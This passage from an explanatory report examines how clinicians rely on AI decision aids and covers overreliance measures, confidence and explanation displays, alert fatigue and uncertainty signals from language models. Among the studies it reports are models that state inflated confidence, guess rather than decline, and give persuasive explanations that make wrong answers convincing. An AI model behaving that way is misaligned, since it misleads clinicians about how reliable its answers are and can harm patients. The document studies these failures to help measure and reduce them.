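Clinicians may read and understand a warning but make the same decision they would have made without it. The warning may also lead them to abandon a correct decision. To find out whether either happens, a developer or hospital has to compare the decisions clinicians make with and without the information, for patients whose outcomes are already known.

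### Setting up the test

A test of the invented sepsis model could use the records of 40 past patients. Each clinician reads a record, decides whether to test the patient for sepsis, sees the model's output and then decides again. The software stores both decisions.

The clinician's decision before seeing the model's output matters because a clinician who agrees with a wrong output might have made the same mistake alone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. In about 120 readings the AI's prediction was wrong, and in 93 of them the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it. Counting all 93 as overreliance would overstate the problem, because in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Only 12 were changes from a right diagnosis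 to a wrong one.

The 40 patients have to include enough cases that the model gets wrong. If it is wrong about 10% of patients, a random selection would contain only about four such cases, so the tester might choose ten. Some of these should be patients outside the applicability domain, such as people who have recently had chemotherapy. The test also needs ordinary patients whom the software flags by mistake, because most flags are false.

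Asking clinicians for a decision before showing them a model's output can change how they act on it. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to diagnose skin conditions either before or after seeing an AI's suggestion. They called participants "deferential" if the only images those participants diagnosed correctly were ones the AI also got right. Among primary care physicians who received a written explanation with the suggestion, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the suggestion came first. Among members of the public it was about 8 points higher on average, though that difference could be due to chance.

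A test in which clinicians make a first decision before seeing the model's output may therefore understate overreliance on a ward where the score is already on the screen when a nurse opens the record. Adding a randomised group that sees the output from the start would measure the difference. Another useful group reviews each record twice without the output, because a second look alone can improve a decision.

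### Two measures of reliance

Two percentages summarise such a test. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept the right answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Low relative AI reliance means underreliance, and low relative self-reliance means overreliance. Someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who ignores it all scores the reverse.

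Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured both in 223 dermatologists. Each dermatologist rated 24 pictures of skin lesions from definitely benign to definitely malignant, and could change each rating after seeing the AI's. The researchers made the AI wrong on 5 of the pictures and told participants it was right about 80% of the time.

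| First decision | AI advice | Cases | Result after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 switched to the right answer (relative AI reliance 10%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 kept the right answer (relative self-reliance 86%) |
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 stayed right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 543 stayed wrong |

The advice led dermatologists to correct 139 wrong decisions and abandon 82 right ones, so accuracy rose by only one percentage point, from about 64% to 65%. A dermatologist who always followed the AI would have been right 79% of the time. The main problem was underreliance, although most of the debate about medical AI concerns overreliance.

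The 10% is probably somewhat too low, because an answer counted as right only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one. A dermatologist who moved from 45 to 58 on a malignant lesion therefore counted as having rejected the advice. The 86% may be too high for a real system, because the researchers placed the AI's errors at random. A real model tends to err on hard cases, where a clinician is less sure of being right.

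Physicians behaved very differently in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). The 46 participants, all working in dermatology, each answered 16 written questions, seeing a language model's answer with links to its sources after giving their own. They switched to correct advice in 110 of the 171 cases where they had first answered wrongly (64%), and kept their correct answer in 31 of the 48 cases where the advice was wrong (65%). They resisted wrong advice less well than the dermatologists in the earlier study, but their accuracy still rose from 71% to 83%, because they had more than three times as many opportunities to gain from the advice as to be misled by it.

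Whether a warning is worth having also depends on the balance between those chances. Suppose every clinician in two groups of 20 judges the same 40 sepsis patients, and the model's output is right for 30 patients and wrong for 10. Before seeing the output, the average clinician is wrong about 9 of the 30 and right about 6 of the 10. Each group then has 180 chances (20 × 9) to accept a correct output and 120 chances (20 × 6) to keep a correct judgement.

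| | Output alone | Output with warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a correct output | 108 of 180 (60%) | 90 of 180 (50%) |
| Kept a correct judgement | 84 of 120 (70%) | 102 of 120 (85%) |
| Errors of underreliance | 72 | 90 |
| Errors of overreliance | 36 | 18 |
| Total | 108 | 108 |

The warnings prevented 18 errors of one kind and caused 18 of the other. Because the total is the same, a tester who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the warnings had no effect.

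The test also contained far more wrong outputs than the hospital will see. If the model is wrong about 10% of patients instead of 25%, the same number of decisions would include 216 chances to accept a correct output and 48 to keep a correct judgement. At the rates in the table, the clinicians would make about 101 errors with the output alone and 115 with the warnings. The warnings would then be worthwhile only if an overreliance error did more than three times as much harm as an underreliance error.

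These percentages are uncertain by at least 6 to 8 points in either direction, and by more if clinicians differ greatly. A test with five clinicians is too small to establish whether clinicians act on the information.

### What showing the uncertainty changes

Much of the research on this question starts from an experiment with members of the public. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to judge from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from a model about as accurate as they were. When people could see the model's confidence in each prediction, they followed its advice more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their final answers did not become more accurate. The researchers suggested that people may also need knowledge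 the model lacks, because someone who rejects an uncertain prediction still has to find a better answer.

Clinicians often have such knowledge, but the results with them are not much better. In a small study, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) showed 28 healthcare professionals advice on breast cancer diagnosis with varying levels of confidence and explanation. High confidence scores raised trust but led to overreliance, which lowered diagnostic accuracy. With low scores, participants trusted and agreed with the advice less and took longer over their diagnoses, but this added caution does not necessarily mean they were right more often.

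Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probability for each disease. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but giving them its probabilities did not improve their diagnoses on average. Diagnoses improved when the AI was nearly certain and got worse when its probability was in the middle of the range, where a display of uncertainty should be useful.

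The researchers found that the radiologists gave the AI's probability too little weight compared with their own opinion. The radiologists also treated the probability as independent evidence, although it and their opinion were based largely on the same image. If one grey patch makes a radiologist suspect pneumonia and also raises the model's probability, treating the two as independent counts the patch twice.

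In the blood-cell study, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, experts who saw uncertainty scores still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The study can't show whether the scores reduced overreliance, because the experts gave no diagnosis before seeing the prediction and nobody judged the images without scores.

Prediction sets have done somewhat better, though only with members of the public so far. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues found that people were more accurate with conformal sets, which grow when the model is less certain, than with fixed-size sets of the same coverage. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) found that on easy images the sets were no better than showing the model's top answer, and sometimes worse. They had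 some advantage on out-of-distribution images, especially when the set was small. The out-of-distribution result is encouraging for patients outside the model's domain, but labelling everyday photographs is very different from diagnosing sepsis.

Trust needs to be measured separately from accuracy because one can rise while the other falls. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 121 healthcare providers judged remotely whether patients had strep throat, using either a familiar checklist (the Centor score) or an AI system that the researchers had programmed to always be right.

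The AI improved providers' predictions, but they trusted it less than the checklist. Average trust was 4.95 for the checklist, 4.65 for an AI presented with performance figures and 4.62 for one that listed the reasons for each prediction. Providers also requested confirmatory throat swabs more often with the AI, at rates of 45% and 51% for the two versions, compared with 30% for the checklist. A trust questionnaire and an accuracy test would have favoured different tools, and neither would have detected the increase in swabs.

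Higher trust is not a sensible goal in itself. Among the 223 dermatologists, those who trusted the AI more accepted more of its advice, both correct and wrong. Yet *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, found that 41 of the 57 studies that measured trust relied mainly on participants' own ratings.

### When calibrated confidence is not enough

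Even perfectly calibrated probabilities can mislead a clinician who has information of her own. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves this by showing that in some situations the best policy is to trust a model more when its confidence is lower, a policy that a reasonable person is unlikely to discover.

Suppose the invented sepsis model estimates a 10% risk of sepsis for 1,000 patients and a 20% risk for another 1,000. It is well calibrated, so 100 patients in the first group and 200 in the second have sepsis. A nurse has also seen every patient and noted whether she was worried. The figures are extreme to make the pattern easy to see.

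| Model's risk | Nurse worried? | Patients | With sepsis | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 900 | 40 | 4% |
| 10% | Yes | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 20% | No | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 20% | Yes | 500 | 175 | 35% |

Among the patients who worry the nurse, those with the lower score are in greater danger. This can happen because a patient with a score of 20% usually has a fever and a fast pulse, which the nurse has noticed and the model has already counted. If a patient with a score of 10% still looks ill to her, she has probably seen something outside the model's six inputs, such as confusion, mottled skin or a scarf over hair lost to chemotherapy.

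With the usual threshold of 15%, the hospital would examine the 1,000 patients who scored 20% and find 200 of the 300 cases. If it ignored the model and examined the 600 patients who worried the nurse, it would find 235. The calibrated model made decisions worse because the nurse followed its score over evidence that the score did not include.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a model's confidence "aligned" if the actual risk never falls when the model's confidence and the person's own confidence each rise or stay the same. The model in the example fails this condition. When the condition holds, at least one of the best policies follows the simple rule of trusting higher confidence more. A developer can meet the condition by calibrating the model separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the software would ask the nurse whether she was worried about the patient.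 If she was and the patient's score was low, it would show 60% instead of 10%.

Tests on four decision tasks suggested that alignment may improve decisions, but none of the tasks was medical. The method also requires the hospital to record nurses' impressions before they see the score, for enough patients to calibrate each group. A rough estimate needs at least about 100 patients in the smallest group. An easier step is to list the model's six inputs beside the score, so the nurse can see that they include her fever reading but not confusion.

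### Whether explanations do the job instead

Many developers hope that clinicians will spot a wrong output if the software gives its reasons. Two large experiments published in 2026 appear to have produced conflicting results on whether they do.

*Nature Medicine* published the study by Xu and colleagues in August 2026. In its experiment with the public, 623 people judged whether 12 moles were cancerous, and the AI was right about 10. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows the change in participants' accuracy in percentage points.

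| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every kind of explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The written explanation had the largest effect in both cases. It still gave the best overall result, a gain of 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, but only because the AI was usually right. If the effects in the table stayed the same, the written explanation would become worse than no explanation once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. Accuracy might fall that far for patients outside the domain.

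The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. The prediction alone raised the share of correct first diagnoses by about 26 percentage points, and the written explanation raised it by about 18, a difference that could be due to chance. The written explanation did improve how well physicians' confidence matched their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI.

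Wrong predictions barely affected the physicians' accuracy, and Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians "were not tripped up" by them. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. They saw roughly 380 wrong predictions. If they would have been right about 11.5% of those cases without AI, wrong advice could have turned only about 44 correct judgements into incorrect ones, and those were divided among eight versions of the experiment.

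Other evidence suggests that training only partly protects clinicians from following wrong suggestions. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians real cases with software that highlighted possible signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians who had finished their training were right 67% of the time, and trainees were never right. Both groups remained confident. The percentages imply that only about ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion, so the gap between the groups could be much smaller than it appears.

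The April 2026 experiment looks more favourable to explanations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, describes how 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 difficult cases from scans and short descriptions. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from the language model GPT-4.

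| Advice | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the top diagnosis | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

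Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so those radiologists received better advice. In cases where the model was right in every group or wrong in every group, the reasoning produced no significant gain. But that analysis left out many cases in which the advice could have made a difference, so it does not prove that the reasoning was useless.

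Showing clinicians several possible answers may not stop them from settling on the first. The list of five contained the right diagnosis 80% of the time, but radiologists still tended to settle on the top entry when it was wrong. The list was not a conformal set, since it always had five entries and no guaranteed coverage. The study also did not record what the radiologists thought before seeing the list, so some may have reached the same wrong diagnosis without it.

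The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In the dermatology study, a language model wrote a justification for a prediction another model had already made. The justification could not improve the prediction, but it could make a wrong one more persuasive. In the radiology study, the reasoning came with the diagnosis and probably improved it. Neither study gives good evidence that an explanation helps clinicians reject wrong outputs more often.

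An earlier experiment on heat maps had a similar result. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure, sometimes with advice from a deliberately biased model. The biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes in its discussion of automation bias that the heat maps did not remove the effect.

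Links to sources are a newer kind of explanation and have the same weakness. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians rated whether each source supported the language model's answer, separately from whether they thought the answer was right. When they saw support for a correct answer, relative AI reliance was 77%, compared with 34% when they saw none. When they saw support for a wrong answer, relative self-reliance was 35%, compared with 92% when they saw none. With that support, they gave up a correct judgement in 15 of 23 cases. The researchers did not assign the ratings at random, and a physician who already found an answer convincing may have read the source more generously. Even so, developers who add sources should test them on wrong answers as well as right ones.

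### From test cases to routine care

Clinicians in an experiment know that someone is studying their decisions, and they see each warning once, whereas on a ward they may see dozens of warnings in a shift. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, the pop-up messages that warn prescribing doctors about allergies, doses or dangerous drug combinations.

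Clinicians often have good reason to override an alert, so a high override rate does not prove that they are careless. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 medication alerts in outpatient care, of which clinicians overrode 53%. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half to be appropriate. They judged 92% of overrides appropriate for allergy alerts, many of which concern old, mild or doubtful reactions, but only 12% for alerts about patients with poor kidney function. A hospital that tracked only the overall rate would not know which alerts to remove or keep. The same applies to warnings about a model's uncertainty, so the hospital should review a separate sample of ignored warnings for each reason the model gives a warning.

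Clinicians become less responsive to warnings that are repeated. In a 2017 study of 112 primary care clinicians, Ancker and colleagues found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a visit, and by 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. A sepsis model that recalculates every hour could show the same chemotherapy warning 24 times a day for one patient. It would be better to show the warning once to each clinician who takes over the patient's care, and again only if the reason for the warning changes.

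Experience with a model may not teach clinicians when it is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented drug. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of label. The physicians learned immediately whether each patient had recovered, so they could have noticed that the labels made no difference.

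Participants gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others, when the correct answer for both was 50. Their general attitude to AI and their opinion of this system made no significant difference to how often they gave the drug. Feedback in real practice is slower and less clear, since a doctor may never learn what happened to a patient who went home. A hospital therefore can't assume that staff will discover a model's limits by using it, and has to tell them what the hospital found when it compared the model's output with patient outcomes.

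Invented patients and written cases leave out much of what affects decisions on a ward. The physicians in the dermatology study could not examine the patient or ask questions, which probably made them depend more on the AI. They also had no other patients waiting and had seen no false alarms earlier that day, which probably made them pay more attention to it. Because of these differences, a fixed correction cannot turn a result from written cases into an estimate for a ward.

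There are still too few studies in real care to fill the gap. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 86% of the 140 studies reported some benefit from combining people and AI, but most measured short-term performance on a task. Even among the 26 studies of treatment decisions, only 4 used patients' clinical outcomes. Of the 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported that these features helped, 22 reported that some formats increased mental effort or led to overreliance, and some reported both.

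A hospital can collect some of the missing evidence itself. Routine logs show whether a clinician acted on an output, but not what the clinician would have done without it. For a random 1 in 50 patients, the software could ask the clinician for a quick judgement before it shows the score, provided that this never delays an urgent alert. With 1,000 visits a week, that would give about 1,000 pairs of decisions a year, each with one decision made before seeing the score and one after. If 5% of these patients had sepsis, only about 50 of the pairs would involve a patient with sepsis, so the hospital would learn about unnecessary tests long before it learned much about missed cases.

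## Reporting uncertainty when the model answers in words

The invented sepsis model takes six inputs and returns one number, whereas a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes any text a person types and returns more text. A doctor could describe the 67-year-old woman in a sentence, mention the chemotherapy, ask what is wrong with her and get three well-written paragraphs in seconds. The language model would then have the information about chemotherapy that the sepsis model lacked. But the reliability of its answer depends on how well it handles questions like that one, and often nobody has tested this.

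A domain statement for the sepsis model can give the tested range of each input, but a language model has no fixed list of inputs. The next question may be about a drug dose, a rash or a discharge letter, and may leave out any detail. The closest substitute is a list of tested tasks, which might state that the developer tested version 3 on naming the most likely diagnosis from 2,000 English emergency notes, and that every other task is untested. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in 2026, but hospitals can already ask vendors for such a list.

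It is also harder to warn users about individual cases, because the text reads equally well whether or not the facts are right. Maximin Lange of King's College London and colleagues saw models give fluent recommendations for patients from settings where nobody had validated the models, with the same confidence score as for a textbook case (*Overcoming the overconfidence problem*, Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026).

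### Four sources of a confidence signal

**Token probabilities.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If it gives "sepsis" a probability of 0.55 and "influenza" 0.35, the software can use these probabilities as a rough measure of confidence. But they measure confidence in the wording as well as in the facts. The model may divide its probability between "sepsis" and "septicaemia", although a doctor would treat them as the same answer. Long answers make this worse. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the whole answer has a probability of 13%, even if every plausible rewording would be just as true. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, notes that token probabilities also become less reliable after developers train a model on human feedback.

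**Agreement between repeated answers.** The software can ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and see whether the answers agree. Suppose it asks ten times for the likeliest cause of the woman's illness. Six answers mean sepsis, in various wordings, three mean influenza and one means a drug reaction. Semantic entropy summarises the disagreement after grouping the answers by meaning:

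semantic entropy = −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.90

The entropy of ten answers grouped by meaning would be 0 if they all meant the same thing and 2.30 if they all meant different things. Without the grouping, software that compared only the text would count ten differently worded answers that all meant sepsis as complete disagreement.

Six "sepsis" answers out of ten are an estimate of how often the model gives that answer, not a 60% chance that the patient has sepsis. With so few samples, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. A developer has to check on past cases how often the majority answer is right at each level of agreement. The method also takes ten times as much computing, and it can't detect an error that the model makes every time. For example, if the doctor forgets to mention the chemotherapy, all ten answers may be influenza.

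The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a figure, such as "8 out of 10". This works with any model and needs no technical access, but the figure is generated text and is usually too high. In a comparison on medical questions, Savage and colleagues found that agreement between repeated answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

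**Training to abstain.** Developers can also change how they reward answers in training. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model scores best by always guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(k + 1). A developer who wants a model to answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right should set the penalty at 9 points. Like the right alert threshold, the right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

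A related approach is to train or instruct the model to ask for missing information. Lange's team developed BODHI, a framework that raised the rate of appropriate clarifying questions from under 8% to 97% in one model and from zero to about 74% in another. They have tested it only on written cases, not with people waiting for an answer.

### Stated confidence about medical images

Senoglu and colleagues tested whether training can make stated confidence more accurate, using two small models and multiple-choice questions about medical images. For each training question, they collected ten answers and taught the model to state a confidence close to the share that were right. They also replaced some images with a black square to teach the model to lower its confidence when the image gave no information. The table gives the results for one of the models, Google's MedGemma. The AUROC here measures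 how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Test set | Right answers before training | Calibration error (ECE), before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 71% | 0.15 and 0.18 | 0.63 and 0.93 |
| Middle | 46% | 0.45 and 0.10 | 0.53 and 0.64 |
| Hardest | 24% | 0.66 and 0.18 | 0.49 and 0.51 |
| Average | 47% | 0.42 and 0.16 | 0.55 and 0.69 |

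Before training, the model answered about a quarter of the hardest questions correctly, while the calibration error implies that its average stated confidence was close to 90%. Training lowered that average to roughly 40%, which was much closer to the model's accuracy. But the AUROC stayed at chance level, so a doctor still couldn't use the stated confidence to decide which answers to check.

On the easiest set, the calibration error rose slightly while the AUROC improved greatly. A competing method had a calibration error of only 0.05 on that set, mostly because it gave nearly every answer a confidence close to the average accuracy. Confidence scores that are nearly all the same don't help anyone choose which answers to check.

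### Recognising that the evidence is incomplete

A doctor may care less about a percentage than about whether the record contains enough evidence to support a diagnosis. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models called ConfiDx to judge this. They compared hospital notes on heart, liver and hormonal diseases with official diagnostic criteria and hid some of the evidence in half of the notes. The models had to give the diagnosis, recognise when the criteria were not met and explain what was missing.

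Without this training, the best of four open models scored 5.7% at recognising insufficient evidence. The score seems to count only the incomplete notes, since random guessing would score 50% on the full set. Untrained models apparently treated almost every note as complete. After training, the models scored 59% to 66%, but they averaged 47% for diseases not in the training data and 50% for notes from another hospital system.

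Five larger commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, scored 45% to 65% on 20 published case reports, while ConfiDx scored 80% to 90%. The commercial models are now well out of date, and each report accounts for five percentage points of a score.

Even the trained models correctly explained the uncertainty only 21% to 25% of the time. This matters because a warning is most useful when it leads to the right test. When medical experts used ConfiDx on 200 cases, they became 10.7% better at recognising uncertainty and 26% better at explaining it, but their diagnoses were not substantially more accurate. The experts entered their own diagnoses first, so the study can't show what would happen if they saw the model's diagnosis from the start.

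Considering several possible diagnoses at once is a related skill. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases in stages, from the differential diagnosis (the first list of possible diagnoses) to tests, final diagnosis and treatment. The models often failed more than 80% of the questions about the differential, and did best on the final diagnosis. The researchers conclude that language models settle on a single answer too early.

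Part of the gap comes from the scoring. An answer passed only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time would get the whole list right only about 20% of the time. In a statistical model of accuracy, the gap between the two kinds of question was about 21 percentage points, which is still large. The researchers switched off the models' optional reasoning, tested no doctors for comparison, and used models that developers have since replaced.

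A less strict test gave a better result. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that, in African primary care, 83% of a model's responses considered alternative diagnoses well and 15% did so only partly. But a response could also earn the top rating by correctly agreeing with the clinician's own list of diagnoses, which is easier than producing one.

### When the model reads text but returns a risk

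Some language models read a patient's notes and return a probability, so developers can check calibration in the usual way. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained such models on notes from a Boston hospital to predict five outcomes, including death within a week of discharge. Their method penalises confident errors and pulls each patient's predicted risk towards the outcome rate among patients with similar notes. For deaths within a week, the Brier score fell from 0.032 to 0.015 (lower is better), and the AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.89.

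The model did improve, but it is still poorly calibrated. Only 0.88% of these patients died within a week, so a model that gave everyone a risk of 0.88% would have a Brier score of about 0.009. The remaining error probably comes from the researchers weighting the two outcomes differently in training, which usually makes predictions of a rare outcome too high. The simple log-odds correction described earlier might remove much of this error, but their main comparison did not include one.

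Wang and colleagues also counted cases of false reassurance, in which the model gave a patient a low risk with low uncertainty but the patient had the outcome. CURA had the lowest rate of false reassurance on four of the five tasks. Miller reports in *Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn’t know* that the researchers suggest software could handle low-uncertainty patients automatically and send the others to a clinician. However, the researchers calculate uncertainty from the predicted risk alone. Their limit for low uncertainty is equivalent to a risk below about 1.3%, so the uncertainty figure adds nothing to the risk figure. It can't distinguish a patient who is truly at low risk from one whose notes are unlike anything in the training data.

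### How often general models guess

Many clinicians use general chatbots instead of medical ones, and general chatbots vary widely in how often they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, includes a test called AA-Omniscience in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The test has 3,000 open questions and scores accuracy and guessing separately. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of questions it answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

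The rate can change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, at the highest effort setting, the rate dropped from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A hospital that has tested one version should test the next one too.

A low hallucination rate does not mean that a model knows much. On one of Artificial Analysis's leaderboards, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate (1%), while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (67%). Suppose one model answers 650 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, a hallucination rate of 50%. It gives 825 answers, of which 175 (21%) are wrong. Another model answers only 50 correctly and guesses wrongly on 1% of the rest. It gives about 60 answers, of which about 10 (16%) are wrong. Despite the second model's much lower hallucination rate, a doctor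 has almost as much reason to check its answers. The share of a model's answers that are wrong is more useful to doctors, and a hospital should measure it on its own medical questions.

### What readers do with a hedge

A confidence signal helps only if the reader understands it. In 2025, Steyvers and colleagues compared models' internal confidence with readers' estimates of how likely the answers were to be right. Readers overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates became more accurate. Developers of a medical tool could likewise measure the model's confidence, for example from repeated answers, and choose wording to match.

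The wording of an uncertainty statement also matters. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and were right more often, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Readers may take the impersonal version to mean that medicine has no settled answer, rather than that the model might be wrong.

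A long answer can also be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, so developers have tried marking uncertainty in more detail. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people without medical jobs to answer eight difficult medical questions using a language model's responses, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before answering. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no uncertainty information, one score for the whole response, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words.

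| What people saw | Agreed with the response | Followed a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| Score for each reasoning step | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Shading on words | 73% | No significant change | No significant change | 65% |

A single score for the whole response did not significantly change agreement or checking. Neither of the more detailed displays made people more accurate, and each had an unwanted effect. Shading increased agreement with the model, perhaps because it made the unshaded words look verified. Scores for each step lowered people's confidence in their own answers (4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.3 without them), yet people checked less. The researchers suggest that the detailed display let people judge reliability without leaving the page. Checking less would be reasonable if the scores were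 accurate, but the researchers deliberately did not select responses for the quality of their scores, and language models' scores are often too high.

The displays differed in design and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the experiment can't show that the level of detail alone caused these effects. All three experiments tested members of the public. Clinicians may respond differently, because they can compare an answer with what they know and with the patient in front of them.

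Until someone has tested these displays with clinicians, a plain sentence is the safest choice. For the woman, the model might write, "Sepsis is the most likely cause, but I'm not sure, because a normal white cell count is hard to interpret after chemotherapy. A lactate test may help." The software should add the hedge only when a tested confidence signal is low, and the developer should record whether people then order the test or check a source.

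### Disclaimers on every answer

A disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor, please consult a professional" does not indicate how uncertain a particular answer is. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou reported in 2025 that the share of language models' answers to health questions that included a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025. For answers about medical images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025.

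The decline matters most for people who don't know that a chatbot can be wrong about medicine. But restoring the disclaimer to every answer would not help anyone decide which answers to doubt. In the earlier example, a model was wrong about 100 of 1,000 cases, and 60 of those errors were among its 200 least certain predictions. With a disclaimer on all 1,000, a reader would have no reason to treat any prediction as more or less likely to be wrong than the overall 10%. A warning on only the 200 would identify a group with a 30% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% for the rest.

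In a study by Metzger and colleagues, cited by Villavicencio and colleagues, general statements about a language model's limitations reduced excessive trust. But a disclaimer that is the same for every answer may make readers rely on the model too little instead of too much, and they are likely to stop noticing it, as clinicians do with repeated alerts. The disclaimer belongs in the domain statement and on the first screen a new user sees, with the list of tasks on which the developer has tested the model.

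## Meeting the US rules for medical devices

What a US developer must tell users about a model's limits depends first on whether the model is legally a medical device. If it is, federal law requires labelling and, for some types of device, lists what the labelling must contain. Much of the official advice about AI is in FDA guidance documents, which are not binding. In those documents, "should" indicates a recommendation, and a developer may take a different approach if it satisfies the underlying law.

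### Which software is a device

The 21st Century Cures Act, a statute of 2016, excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
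3. It supports a health care professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

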